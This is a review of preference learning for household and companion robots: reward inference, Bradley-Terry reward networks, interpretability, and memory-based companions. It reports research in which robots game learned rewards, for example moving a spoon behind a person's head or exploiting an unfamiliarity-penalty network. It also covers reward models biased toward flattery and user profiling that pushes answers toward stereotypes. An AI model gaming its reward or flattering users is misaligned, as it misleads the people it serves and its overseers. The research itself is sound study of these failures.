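Woodworth expects that situations that reveal a preference will seldom arise on their own, so the robot may have to create them. Moving a cup is a gentle way to do this. Hiding the white cup to see whether Marta climbs on a chair for the blue one would also be informative, but nobody should build a robot that does this. Even safe rearrangements could upset someone with a poor memory, and repeatedly putting one cup at the front may change Marta's taste, as repetition can with music and quizzes.

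The robot can also ask. Woodworth suggests that it ask the person to make a diagnostic movement, such as raising an arm, and explain why the movement matters. If Marta understands this and still doesn't raise her arm, she probably can't. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, favours asking people to compare two possible robot behaviours. People's own demonstrations are often a poor guide to what they want, because a robot is hard to steer by remote control and people have limited attention. Comparisons avoid this problem, but each one gives little information, so Bıyık's methods select the questions whose answers should reveal the most.

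What the robot can learn depends on which question it asks. Marta would say yes to "Shall I put out the white cup as usual?" under all three explanations. "Would you use the blue cup if I kept it down here?" separates difficulty reaching from the other two. But her answer is also behaviour, and the robot still has to assume how it relates to what she wants. If she would rather not admit that her shoulder hurts, she may say she doesn't care for the blue cup.

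### Wrong assumptions about people

Some assumptions about how people choose are unavoidable, so it matters whether small errors in them make the inferred reward wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares the standard models of how people choose. Under the model in which people always choose the best option, any departure that affects behaviour can make the inferred reward wrong. The model in which people choose better options with higher probability tolerates many kinds of departure. A third common model, in which people are also rewarded for keeping their options varied, falls somewhere in between.

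None of the three is robust to mistakes about the discount factor or about what people's actions lead to. Both mistakes are easy to make with someone like Marta. Suppose a daily stretch takes 1 point of effort and brings her 10 points of relief a month later. If she discounts by 10% a day, that relief is worth only 0.4 points to her now, so she skips the stretch. A robot that assumes she discounts by 1% a day would expect her to stretch for any relief worth more than 1.4 points. When she doesn't, it would infer that relief for her shoulder is worth at most 1.4 points to her, about a seventh of its true value.

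In the top-shelf example, the robot makes the second mistake if it assumes that reaching for a cup always ends with a cup in the hand. For Marta it sometimes ends with broken china on the floor, so the robot has to explain her caution in some other way, and the obvious explanation is that she dislikes the cup. Skalse also cites work on a related error, in which the learner is wrong about which options the person had. A robot would make this error if it counted a cup Marta can't reach as one of her options. In some of the cases studied, the consequences were catastrophic.

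Designers can try to make their models of people more realistic. Some models now account for people's dislike of risk or their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. According to Skalse, one group's experiments confirmed that bad models lead to large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them. Another group tried to learn the model of human choice from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse doubts that anyone will completely eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

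Designers can still infer what people want from what they do, but they should be modest about their conclusions. They can reasonably assume that people don't want to fall, that high shelves are harder for some people to reach than for others, and that someone who strains towards a thing probably wants it. An advantage of such assumptions is that other people can read them and object. But they can also be unfair to individuals. A robot that assumes every older person avoids the top shelf because of frailty will keep fetching things for someone who can reach that shelf easily but prefers a cup kept lower down.

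### Learning from what people ask for

Recent household robots tend to combine watching with some form of asking. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that compares the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they ask the robot to do. A vision-language model looks at images of the person and rates each task as high, medium or low on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory. A simple statistical model then learns which demands are associated with requests for help. It uses only data from the past seven days, so it can adapt if the person's physical condition changes.

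PARAssist uses this model to interpret vague requests. When someone says "help me with the laundry", it generates ten possible tasks and scores each one on how well it fits the situation and how likely this person is to want help with it. It then multiplies the two scores and offers the two tasks with the highest products.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with videos of three invented user histories. The first user asked for help whenever a task required reaching high, the second when it required bending down, and the third when it required heavy lifting. All three histories ended with the same laundry request. The system most often suggested fetching a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer for the first user, a sock from the floor for the second, and the detergent for the third. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its two suggestions both matched the history and helped with the laundry.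 Without the personal score, neither suggestion involved reaching high in seven of the first user's ten trials. The full system took about a minute to generate its candidates. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded in only 25 of 30 trials.

These trials show that PARAssist can detect a clear pattern that researchers planted, but not that it understands what real users want. Aliasghari and Nejat plan user studies to find out. Requests are still a sensible source of evidence about what people want. If Marta asks for a bowl from the top shelf, she shows that she wants the bowl and would rather not reach for it. Watching her use the white cup couldn't show this. It's still unclear whether she can't reach the bowl or prefers not to, but that hardly matters for fetching it.

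The same difficulty arises with people who don't ask for help. PARAssist treats every task a person does alone as an example of a task they don't need help with. If Marta stretched painfully for a plate every morning and said nothing, the system would learn that she likes to reach for things herself. If she neither took the blue cup nor asked for it, the system would learn nothing about the cup.

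Aliasghari and Nejat review other recent systems that combine the two kinds of evidence in different ways. One, from 2026, watches how a person does their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and also lets them press buttons to show approval or disapproval. Another, from 2025, watches people arrange objects and then asks them questions to work out the general rule they were following. A third, also from 2025, describes chores by abstract properties such as fragility, and uses the person's earlier feedback to predict whether they would want the robot to do a new one. If a person has told the robot to leave the wine glasses alone, they might not have to tell it to leave the vase alone too. But the robot could misjudge the vase if the person was protecting the glasses because they had belonged to the person's mother, and not because they were fragile.

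## Neural reward models that match people's choices and still learn the wrong thing

Woodworth and colleagues had to decide in advance which features of an exercise might matter to a person, such as standing up. A neural network doesn't need such a list. It learns from people's choices between pairs of behaviours how to compute a reward from raw measurements, such as joint angles, distances and forces. This lets a robot learn preferences its designers never thought of. But the learned reward consists of thousands of weights instead of a short formula, and a network that predicts people's choices almost perfectly can still reward a robot for doing something nobody wants.

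### From choices to a reward

NAO asked people which of two exercises they had preferred and kept a table of wins. A reward network uses the same kind of answer to learn a score for every moment of a behaviour. The behaviour's total reward, r, is the sum of those scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then gives the probability that a person will prefer behaviour B to behaviour A:

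P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the noisy-choice formula from the example of Marta's cups, applied to two options. Suppose a robot can hand over a cup quickly, which the network scores at 2, or slowly, which it scores at 3.5. The predicted chance that the person prefers the slow handover is 33.1 / (7.4 + 33.1), or 82%, and it depends only on the difference of 1.5 between the two scores.

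Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises this loss, added up over all the pairs:

loss = −ln P(the behaviour the person chose)

If the person chose the slow handover, the loss for that pair is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If they chose the quick one, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, and training makes a larger correction. After this training, the robot practises by reinforcement learning, using the network's score as its reward.

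Makers usually check a neural reward model by holding back some pairs of behaviours from training and counting how often the model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. This seems a reasonable test of whether the model has learned the right thing.

### The spoon behind the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that testing whether a reward model matches people's choices can be badly misleading. They used simulated robots on three main tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

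The researchers used each task's known "true" reward, rather than human participants, to decide which behaviour in each pair was better. This made the study less realistic, but it let them check both the learned reward and the robot's eventual behaviour against the true reward.

To get varied behaviours, the researchers trained an expert robot on the true reward and then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. In the largest experiment, they collected 324 behaviours and compared every pair, making 52,326 comparisons. A person making one comparison every ten seconds would need about 145 hours. The reward network for feeding took in 40 numbers and had roughly 13,000 weights. The researchers tested each network on 1,770 pairs of new behaviours, then trained a robot on that network's scores for a million steps.

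| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues ruled out another possible cause of the bad behaviour, that the robot had failed to learn to maximise its reward. They used each learned reward to score the badly behaved robot and the successful one, and in all three tasks the badly behaved robot scored higher. For feeding, it averaged 277 and the successful robot averaged 124. With a gap that large, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person would almost certainly prefer the worse robot.

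The feeding robot went wrong because almost all the training behaviours approached the mouth from the front. The network should have learned to reward a short distance between spoon and mouth, but it mostly learned to reward the signed difference in their positions, which keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth.

| Spoon's position | Signed difference | Reward for being close | Reward for signed difference |
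|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past it, behind the head | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the mouth, so no comparison made there could distinguish them, just as Marta's mornings could not distinguish between three explanations of her behaviour. The learned reward correctly ranked feeding above spilling the food, but it ranked moving the spoon behind the person's head above both.

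Reward misidentification, as Tien and colleagues call it, occurs when a learned reward passes its test but leads to poor behaviour when a robot maximises it. The test uses pairs of behaviours like those in the training data. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest score anywhere, so it tends to find behaviours on which the network was neither trained nor tested, and where its scores may be wrong.

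The reaching robot found such a place by folding its arm and spinning very fast. High speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the network extended this pattern to speeds outside that data.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this with a failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and the agents learned to run right instead of fetching it. The game gave those agents the correct reward throughout training, but a robot that learns from preferences can learn the wrong reward first and then also fail in the way the agents did.

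### What makes it worse, and what helps

More data helped in some tasks. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching robot's success rate never rose above 1.3%. In a fourth task, where a simulated animal has to run forwards, the larger datasets produced a reward that was roughly right. Tien and colleagues think this is because the true reward is simple, depending almost entirely on forward speed.

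Irrelevant inputs did a lot of harm in the reaching task. The task's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these inputs greatly improved the robot's performance. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the network was misled by an input it needed, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

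Missing inputs can be just as damaging. When the feeding network received no information about the food, its robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time. With full information, the success rate in this comparison was 97%, far above the 60% in the main experiment, so the failure depends heavily on the set-up.

Noisy choices also made the robots worse, with little effect on the networks' test accuracy. One simulated user chose between behaviours with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it occasionally preferred the worse one. In one set of tests, this mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Networks trained on these noisy choices did at least as well on held-out pairs as networks trained on perfect choices, but their robots performed far worse. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%.

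Real people's feedback is probably noisier than that. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback that 50 people gave while watching agents play three games and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour.

The obvious remedies had little success. Larger networks did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for entering situations unlike those in the training data, but a second network judged which situations were unfamiliar, and the robot exploited that network too. In a preliminary test, they spent 50 rounds adding comparisons that involved the robot's latest behaviour and retraining the reward. The robots still did badly, even though the reward networks passed their tests.

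The scratching robot improved sharply when the researchers gave its network one extra input indicating whether a proper scratch had just occurred. A scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the network had not learned to combine these by itself. But this fix requires the designer to list features by hand again.

### Looking inside a reward

If the usual test can't detect these errors, makers might find them by examining the reward itself. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this could be easier than examining the robot's policy, because goals are often simpler than the means of achieving them. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but knows that they will arrive at the airport.

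The researchers used saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly, and then tested their guesses with artificial inputs. In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square and nothing otherwise, and the network learned to reproduce these points. The saliency map suggested that the network's output did not depend on where the goal had been. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the network gave almost full reward, as if the agent had arrived. It had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is standing on the goal square.

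Michaud and colleagues trained neural reward models directly on the correct rewards, which should be easier than learning from human choices. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model still relied most on the score display.

However, makers can't predict what a robot will do just from knowing that its reward is odd. When the researchers added a second goal to the grid world, the network's output changed completely, but agents trained on it still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A saliency map treats all changes in the output alike, even though doubling every reward is harmless and a tiny change that swaps the best two options can alter what the robot does.

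Tien and colleagues also used saliency maps on the feeding robot. The reward rose with the signed difference at nearly every moment, when it should have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. The diagnosis is clear, but the researchers knew the true reward and could watch the robot fail. Someone with only the map would first have to suspect that the spoon might go behind the head.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, dealt with some of the irrelevant variation by simplifying the reward before plotting it. They used a known result about changes of this form:

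r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever Φ is. For example, ignoring discounting, a robot might earn a point for every step towards a door and lose one for every step away. The points gained and lost on a detour cancel out, so these points don't affect which route is best, and removing them leaves only the reward for arriving. Jenner and Gleave used a computer to search for the Φ that made most rewards close to zero, or made them change as smoothly as possible.

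Simplifying the reward worked well when Jenner and Gleave had deliberately complicated a simple one. But rewards learned from preferences in a small grid world still looked very noisy after being simplified. Jenner and Gleave suggest that the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the network had learned, which would be useful to know.

A bigger limitation is that a plot may not cover every possible move. Researchers could plot the reward for every move in a grid of 100 squares, but for a simulated car in hilly terrain they plotted it only along an expert's drives. If a maker plotted the feeding robot's reward only along expert feeding movements, the plot would look fine even if the reward for moving the spoon behind the user's head was wrong, because an expert would never move it there.

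### Rewards that are readable from the start

Designers can also restrict the reward to a form that people can read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and gives one reward for each final answer. The program first estimates an overall score for each behaviour from people's comparisons and spreads it evenly over the behaviour's moments. It then adds the questions that best separate high scores from low ones, and removes those that contribute too little.

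They collected preferences from 62 people for four simulated tasks. In two of them, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, the resulting agents did nearly as well as agents trained on preferences computed from the true reward. In a third task, a car had to drive to a goal but sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The tree for this task gave, in outline:

- the highest reward for being very close to the goal
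- a smaller reward for being fairly close
- a penalty, further away, for leaving a narrow lane straight ahead of the start
- some reward, in that lane, for facing away from the goal

The last two rules are clearly wrong, and Bewley and Lecue could explain the penalty. The car always started facing right, and most successful drives in the data went straight ahead, so the tree gave reward for being in that lane as well as for arriving. This is the same kind of mistake as the spoon behind the head, but here the makers could find it by reading the reward.

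Readability did not prevent the mistake, though. These tasks also involved far fewer measurements than feeding, and a tree that had to test 40 inputs might be too large to follow. Bewley and Lecue had more success when one person gave feedback while the agent was learning, as long as the comparisons were spread over enough of its training. This person could correct new misbehaviour as it appeared. Tien and colleagues had retrained repeatedly without achieving this, but their tasks were harder.

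One compromise is to keep some readable features and have a neural network learn one more. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) did this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* for 15 drivers, who each made 175 choices between simulated manoeuvres. The extra feature improved predictions of new choices for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The researchers interpreted this feature by holding most inputs fixed and plotting how it varied with the rest.

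For one driver, the plot showed a preference for staying just to the left of another car, with no difference between being in front of it and behind it. The network had received only the distance between the cars, so it couldn't distinguish front from back. When the researchers added an input that did, the results showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The feeding robot had the reverse problem because it used a signed difference where only distance mattered.

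### What interpretability can do now

Research has since moved largely to language models, whose reward models score text. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can often label these features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built in, so that makers can trace each score to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features that mattered most for preferences about truthfulness. Four of them were directly about whether a statement is correct, which is reassuring, but another was about jokes and pranks.

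Other methods explain the choices in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preferences into written principles that people can check for bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also used its explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspicious patterns in a reward model's scoring, including higher scores for needless elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. Retraining against these patterns improved three reward models' results on bias tests and left their general ability largely intact.

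These methods improve on saliency maps, but the faults in reward models persist. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, which researchers had known about for years. A simple correction inside the model reduced some biases, but not others, without making the rewards worse.

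The most relevant work for personalisation lets people correct what a model has inferred about them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write reasons for choosing each of two options, condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth or humour, and judge how options compare on each one. They then located each dimension in the preference model's numerical representation. The model learns a Bradley-Terry reward from those ten dimensions alone and can show users statements about what they like.

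They tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. After 20 choices per person, the named dimensions predicted further choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people pick a level for each inference, from "skip" to "love" for films, added another 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

In a simpler version, people could only accept or remove each inference. This added 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no detectable difference for films (−0.7 points). Yet the film group clearly preferred the profiles that included their edits, and rated the predictions as more accurate. So a robot's owner could correct a description of their tastes and approve of the result without the robot getting any better at predicting what they want. Asking the user is still worthwhile, but makers should also test the corrected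 model on new choices.

All these newer methods deal with text, or with options that text can describe, so they suit a robot's conversation better than its movements. It is harder to see how they would have caught the feeding robot's mistake, which lay in the sign of a coordinate.

### Teaching a robot by ranking its movements

*Improving through Interaction* presents a recent algorithm for learning preferences about movement, CMA-ES-IG (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Information Gain). An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns to describe each movement with a few numbers, so nobody has to define what makes a gesture good. The researchers compressed 1,000 ways for a robot arm to hand over an object into four numbers each, and 1,500 gestures by Blossom, a small tabletop robot, into six.

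The algorithm then searches among these numbers:

1. It draws many candidate movements from a cloud around its current best guess.
2. It sorts them into three clusters and shows the person a movement from the centre of each, so that the three look clearly different.
3. The person ranks the three from worst to best.
4. It moves the cloud towards the movements the person liked, and stretches it in directions that look promising. It also updates a separate estimate of the person's reward.

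The reward estimate extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. If three gestures have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being ranked first. The second then has a 73% chance of being ranked above the third, so the chance of that exact ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

The method combines two older ones, CMA-ES and information gain. CMA-ES alone improves its suggestions over time, but they are often too similar to rank reliably. The information-gain method picks the questions from which the robot should learn the most. These questions tend to compare movements that the person is predicted to like equally, so the suggestions don't improve even when the robot is learning well.

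Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used all three methods to teach the arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach Blossom to look happy, sad and angry. They rated the methods on scales from 0 to 8 and ranked them from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Method | Seemed to adapt | Easy to use | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

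People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, although its advantage over information gain in ease of use was not significant. The study couldn't measure which method had learned their preferences best, because nobody knew what those preferences were. In an idealised simulation, information gain was more accurate with four dimensions, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate only with 16 or more. In four simulated robot tasks, the difference in accuracy was small. The participants may therefore have preferred the robot that improved most visibly over one that had learned their preferences equally well or slightly better.

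Blossom's user model has six numbers, as Robovie II's did, but Robovie's had names such as personal distance and gesture speed. An autoencoder learns whatever numbers help it reconstruct movements, and nothing in its training makes any of them correspond to a quality people recognise. The researchers note that users don't directly observe or reason about these numbers. In one of their simulations, on the design of a robot's face, they used hand-made dimensions that are easy to name, such as the distance between the eyes.

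A designer could try to name Blossom's dimensions by changing one number at a time and watching the robot. If changing one number made the head rise and the nod speed up together, "energetic" might be a fair label, though another viewer might call the same gesture nervous. Starting from the words, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, would probably work better. The designer would ask people which of two gestures looks more energetic, repeat this for many pairs, and find the direction among the six numbers that best fits their answers. Blossom's makers could then tell a user "you seem to prefer energetic gestures" and let the user disagree.

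## Companion robots that combine a language model with a memory of the user

Nobody can tell what Blossom's user likes from the six numbers in its user model. A companion robot built on a large language model can keep its user model in ordinary sentences, such as "Marta's shoulder hurts when she cooks". Anyone can read that sentence, and Marta can correct it. How the robot then uses the sentence is much harder to follow, because the sentence becomes a few words in the input of a very large neural network.

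### One remark, from speech to action

Kim is a humanoid robot head in Stuttgart with 14 pneumatic actuators that move its head and face. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, gave it an episodic memory, a store of particular past exchanges. Suppose that Marta, whose robot watched her make tea, now has one with Kim's software. One evening she tells it, "My shoulder hurts, so I'm just having soup." The remark goes through these steps:

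1. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. A language model rates her emotional state on two scales from −1 to 1. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited.
3. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The robot stores the remark with its embedding and the emotion ratings.
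4. Three weeks later, Marta asks what she should eat tonight. The robot converts the question into an embedding too, fetches the memories most similar to it, and ranks them.
5. It copies the top few into the language model's prompt, along with instructions to use memories naturally and not all at once.
6. The model writes a reply, and the robot speaks it while moving its lips.

The ranking in step 4 uses this formula:

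score = 50·similarity + strength

strength = (3·T + 2·ln(1 + N) + 1.5·L)·E

T starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each day since the robot stored the memory. L starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 for each day since the robot last retrieved it. Neither goes below 0. N is the number of times the robot has retrieved the memory, and E rises from 1 to about 1.7 as the emotion gets more intense.

For Marta's question, suppose her remark about soup has a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of −0.4, and the robot has never retrieved it, so L is measured from the day it was stored. Suppose also that the competing memory is emotionally neutral and two months old, but the robot has retrieved it 20 times, most recently yesterday.

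| Memory | Similarity | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, one day after the remark | 0.50 | 5.6 | 30.6 |
| Soup, three weeks after the remark | 0.50 | 0 | 25.0 |
| "Marta loves risotto" | 0.42 | 7.5 | 28.5 |

If only the top memory goes into the prompt, it will be the soup the next day and the risotto three weeks later. That change may suit Marta, since her shoulder will probably have recovered by then. But the formula doesn't account for recovery, so it would also drop a remark about a permanent injury.

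It also behaves a little differently from how its designers describe it. They meant strength to break ties, but here it outweighs a clear difference in similarity. They meant emotional memories to fade more slowly, but E multiplies a sum that reaches 0 after 20 days without a retrieval, so the strength is then 0 however upset Marta was. Because N never falls, frequent retrieval makes a memory easier to retrieve again. Risotto could keep its place for years, much as music did in the example of the robot that offered music or a quiz.

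An engineer can work all this out on paper, except for the similarity, which a neural network computes. In other designs, a language model also manages the memory. In *M2HRI* (2026), Hasan, Lee and colleagues describe a system for two NAO robots, each with its own memory of facts about the user and of past events. A language model selects what to store, retrieve and discard as redundant. If Marta's remark were missing from such a memory, her robot's makers might be unable to find out why.

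### What memory adds for people who watch

Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested Kim's memory with 43 people, most of them students. The participants filled in a questionnaire about six things, including their name, comfort food, hobby and dream destination. The researchers entered the answers into the robot's memory by hand, so no remark went through the process described above. A week later, each person watched two videos in which Kim replied to the same six prompts. In one, it gave generic answers, such as suggesting pizza, and in the other it used what that person had written, such as suggesting ramen to someone whose comfort food was ramen.

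People rated Kim as more sociable with a memory than without one, by 4.40 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale (0.60 standard deviations). The largest gains were in trustworthiness and warmth. Ratings of how disturbing Kim seemed were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.22, which Aschenbrenner and colleagues take as a sign that personal recall did not make people uncomfortable. But both ratings are slightly above the middle of the scale, so people found Kim somewhat unsettling either way, and the memories were harmless facts they had just supplied. People might respond differently to a robot that brought up Marta's shoulder in front of visitors. Overall, 63% preferred the version with a memory, though this could be chance (p = 0.09).

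The experiment shows that people like a robot that mentions their preferences. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't show that the retrieval formula helped, because a program that pasted "ramen" into a fixed sentence might have done as well. The experiment also didn't test forgetting.

Only 15 of Hasan and colleagues' 105 participants judged memory. The others judged the robots' personalities or how well the two took turns. The 15 watched videos of someone else talking to the two NAOs about favourite colours, foods and activities, once with long-term memory on and once with it off.

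| Rating | Average gain with memory (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate recall | 2.5 points (1.7 to 3.4) | 1.68 |
| Awareness of the user's preferences | 2.7 points (2.2 to 3.1) | 3.27 |
| Naturalness | 1.0 point (0.3 to 1.7) | 0.80 |

Long-term memory therefore improved preference awareness much more than naturalness. The version without it was impersonal but still coherent because, as Hasan and colleagues explain, both versions could keep track of the current conversation.

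The 3.27 is so high partly because it is the average gain divided by the spread of the gains, and the 15 viewers agreed closely. They had good reason to agree, since a robot with its long-term memory off can hardly show that it knows a person's favourite colour. That rating therefore mostly confirms that viewers noticed the difference between the videos. The gain in naturalness is smaller but more informative, because the set-up did not guarantee it.

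### Predicting what each person will find appropriate

A robot won't always be able to work out how to behave from what Marta has told it. She may never have mentioned whether it should vacuum while she has guests. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) address this by putting into practice Huang and colleagues' proposal to treat social robots as recommender systems. If people who share Marta's other opinions dislike having a robot vacuum around guests, she probably dislikes it too.

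StARS gives every person, scene and action a list of numbers, which it learns from ratings. It predicts how appropriate a person will find an action like this:

1. It multiplies the person's numbers by the scene's numbers, one by one.
2. It adds a second list that describes the scene regardless of who is judging it.
3. It multiplies the result by the action's numbers and adds up the products.
4. It adds three offsets: one for the average rating, one for the scene, and one for how generous this person's ratings usually are.

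In an invented example with two numbers per list, the scene is (1, 2), the list in step 2 is (0.5, 0.5), and the offsets add up to 2. Marta's numbers are (1, −0.5), and her neighbour's are (1, 0.5). Vacuuming is (0.4, 0.8), and carrying drinks is (0.8, 0.2). For Marta, steps 1 and 2 give (1.5, −0.5), so vacuuming scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 2 = 2.2 and carrying drinks scores 3.1. For her neighbour, vacuuming scores 3.8 and carrying drinks scores 3.5. The robot should therefore carry drinks at Marta's and vacuum at her neighbour's.

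Ozbey and colleagues tested this on stored ratings, not on a live robot. In one collection, 444 people gave 9,238 sets of ratings for things a robot might do in a simulated living room, such as mopping, carrying food or starting a conversation. With the best scene model, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57 when StARS took account of who was rating. In a second collection, about robots moving around people, it rose only from 0.92 to 0.94. Just 12 people gave these ratings, and the model that ignored who was rating was already very accurate.

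The improvement in the living room is large and appeared with all five scene models, but it doesn't necessarily mean a robot would choose better actions. Some people give high ratings to everything. Learning this makes predictions more accurate, but it raises a person's predicted scores for all actions equally, so the robot's choice stays the same. If Marta rated every action one point lower, her scores would be 1.2 and 2.1, and the robot would still serve drinks. Ozbey and colleagues compared StARS with models that had no information about the rater. Comparing it with a model given only how generously each person rates, or counting how often StARS picked the person's favourite action, would have shown how much it had learned about tastes.

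The numbers StARS stores for Marta, (1, −0.5), mean nothing to her, and she couldn't correct them, but StARS turns them into a choice with a few multiplications and additions. Kim, by contrast, stores sentences that she could correct in a minute, then passes them to a network whose workings nobody can write down.

### A readable memory and an unreadable use of it

Some designers let users see the memory, the part of these systems that people can read. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion, without a robot body, that talks with older people about their lives. The researchers designed it with 11 older adults and tested it with 20 others, who could see its memory as it grew and edit or delete entries. Participants found it very easy to use, giving it an average of 87.75 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

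But editing the memory controls only what goes into the prompt. Suppose Marta's robot has stored the sentences "Marta's shoulder hurts when she cooks" and "Marta likes to do things herself". When she gets up to make dinner, the robot might offer help, suggest soup, or keep quiet. The memory doesn't rank one sentence above the other. Robovie's formula had explicit weights for movement and gaze, so anyone could dispute them. A language model also has weights, but none of them represents how much Marta's independence matters.

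The same memory doesn't always have the same effect. Aschenbrenner and colleagues report that the way Kim mentioned stored preferences ranged from natural to scripted, although every memory came from the same questionnaire and went through the same system.

Makers can still test by experiment whether a memory affects the robot's answers. They can ask the robot the same question 20 times with the sentence about the shoulder in its memory and 20 times without it. If it suggests soup 14 times with the sentence and 3 times without, the sentence clearly matters for that question. This method doesn't require looking inside the model, could also be used on Pepper's handshake policy, and works for any memory that somebody thinks of testing. But a memory of several hundred sentences has a huge number of combinations, and the effect of each may vary from question to question.

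### The picture of the user that nobody wrote down

A language model may also respond to traits that aren't in the memory. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models infer demographic attributes from a person's questions alone, and warned that systems which log these guesses can build profiles that users can't inspect or correct. If Marta's robot treats her as frail because of how she talks, deleting the sentence about her shoulder from its memory won't stop it.

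Researchers have tried to read these inferences from the model's internal activity, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the user from that activity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

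The researchers then built a dashboard that showed these predictions beside the chat and let people change them. Changing a prediction altered the model's internal activity, and often its answers. When they set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and, after setting the status to low, got a plan for eight days.

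Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even when it was wrong about a user, it could correctly show how the chatbot had classified them, which is more useful for predicting what a system will do than being right about the user. For example, the dashboard listed one man as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

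The probes' high scores later proved to be weaker evidence than they seemed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without using any language model's activity.

| Attribute | Chen's probes | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The invented users had more or less stated their attributes, so a probe could succeed by picking up traces of their words. Garg concludes that the scores can't establish that the model has a picture of its user, but they don't rule it out. The flights and the shortened holiday are separate evidence that Garg's test doesn't address. They show that something in the model's activity can push its answers towards a stereotype, but not how often this happens when nobody intervenes.

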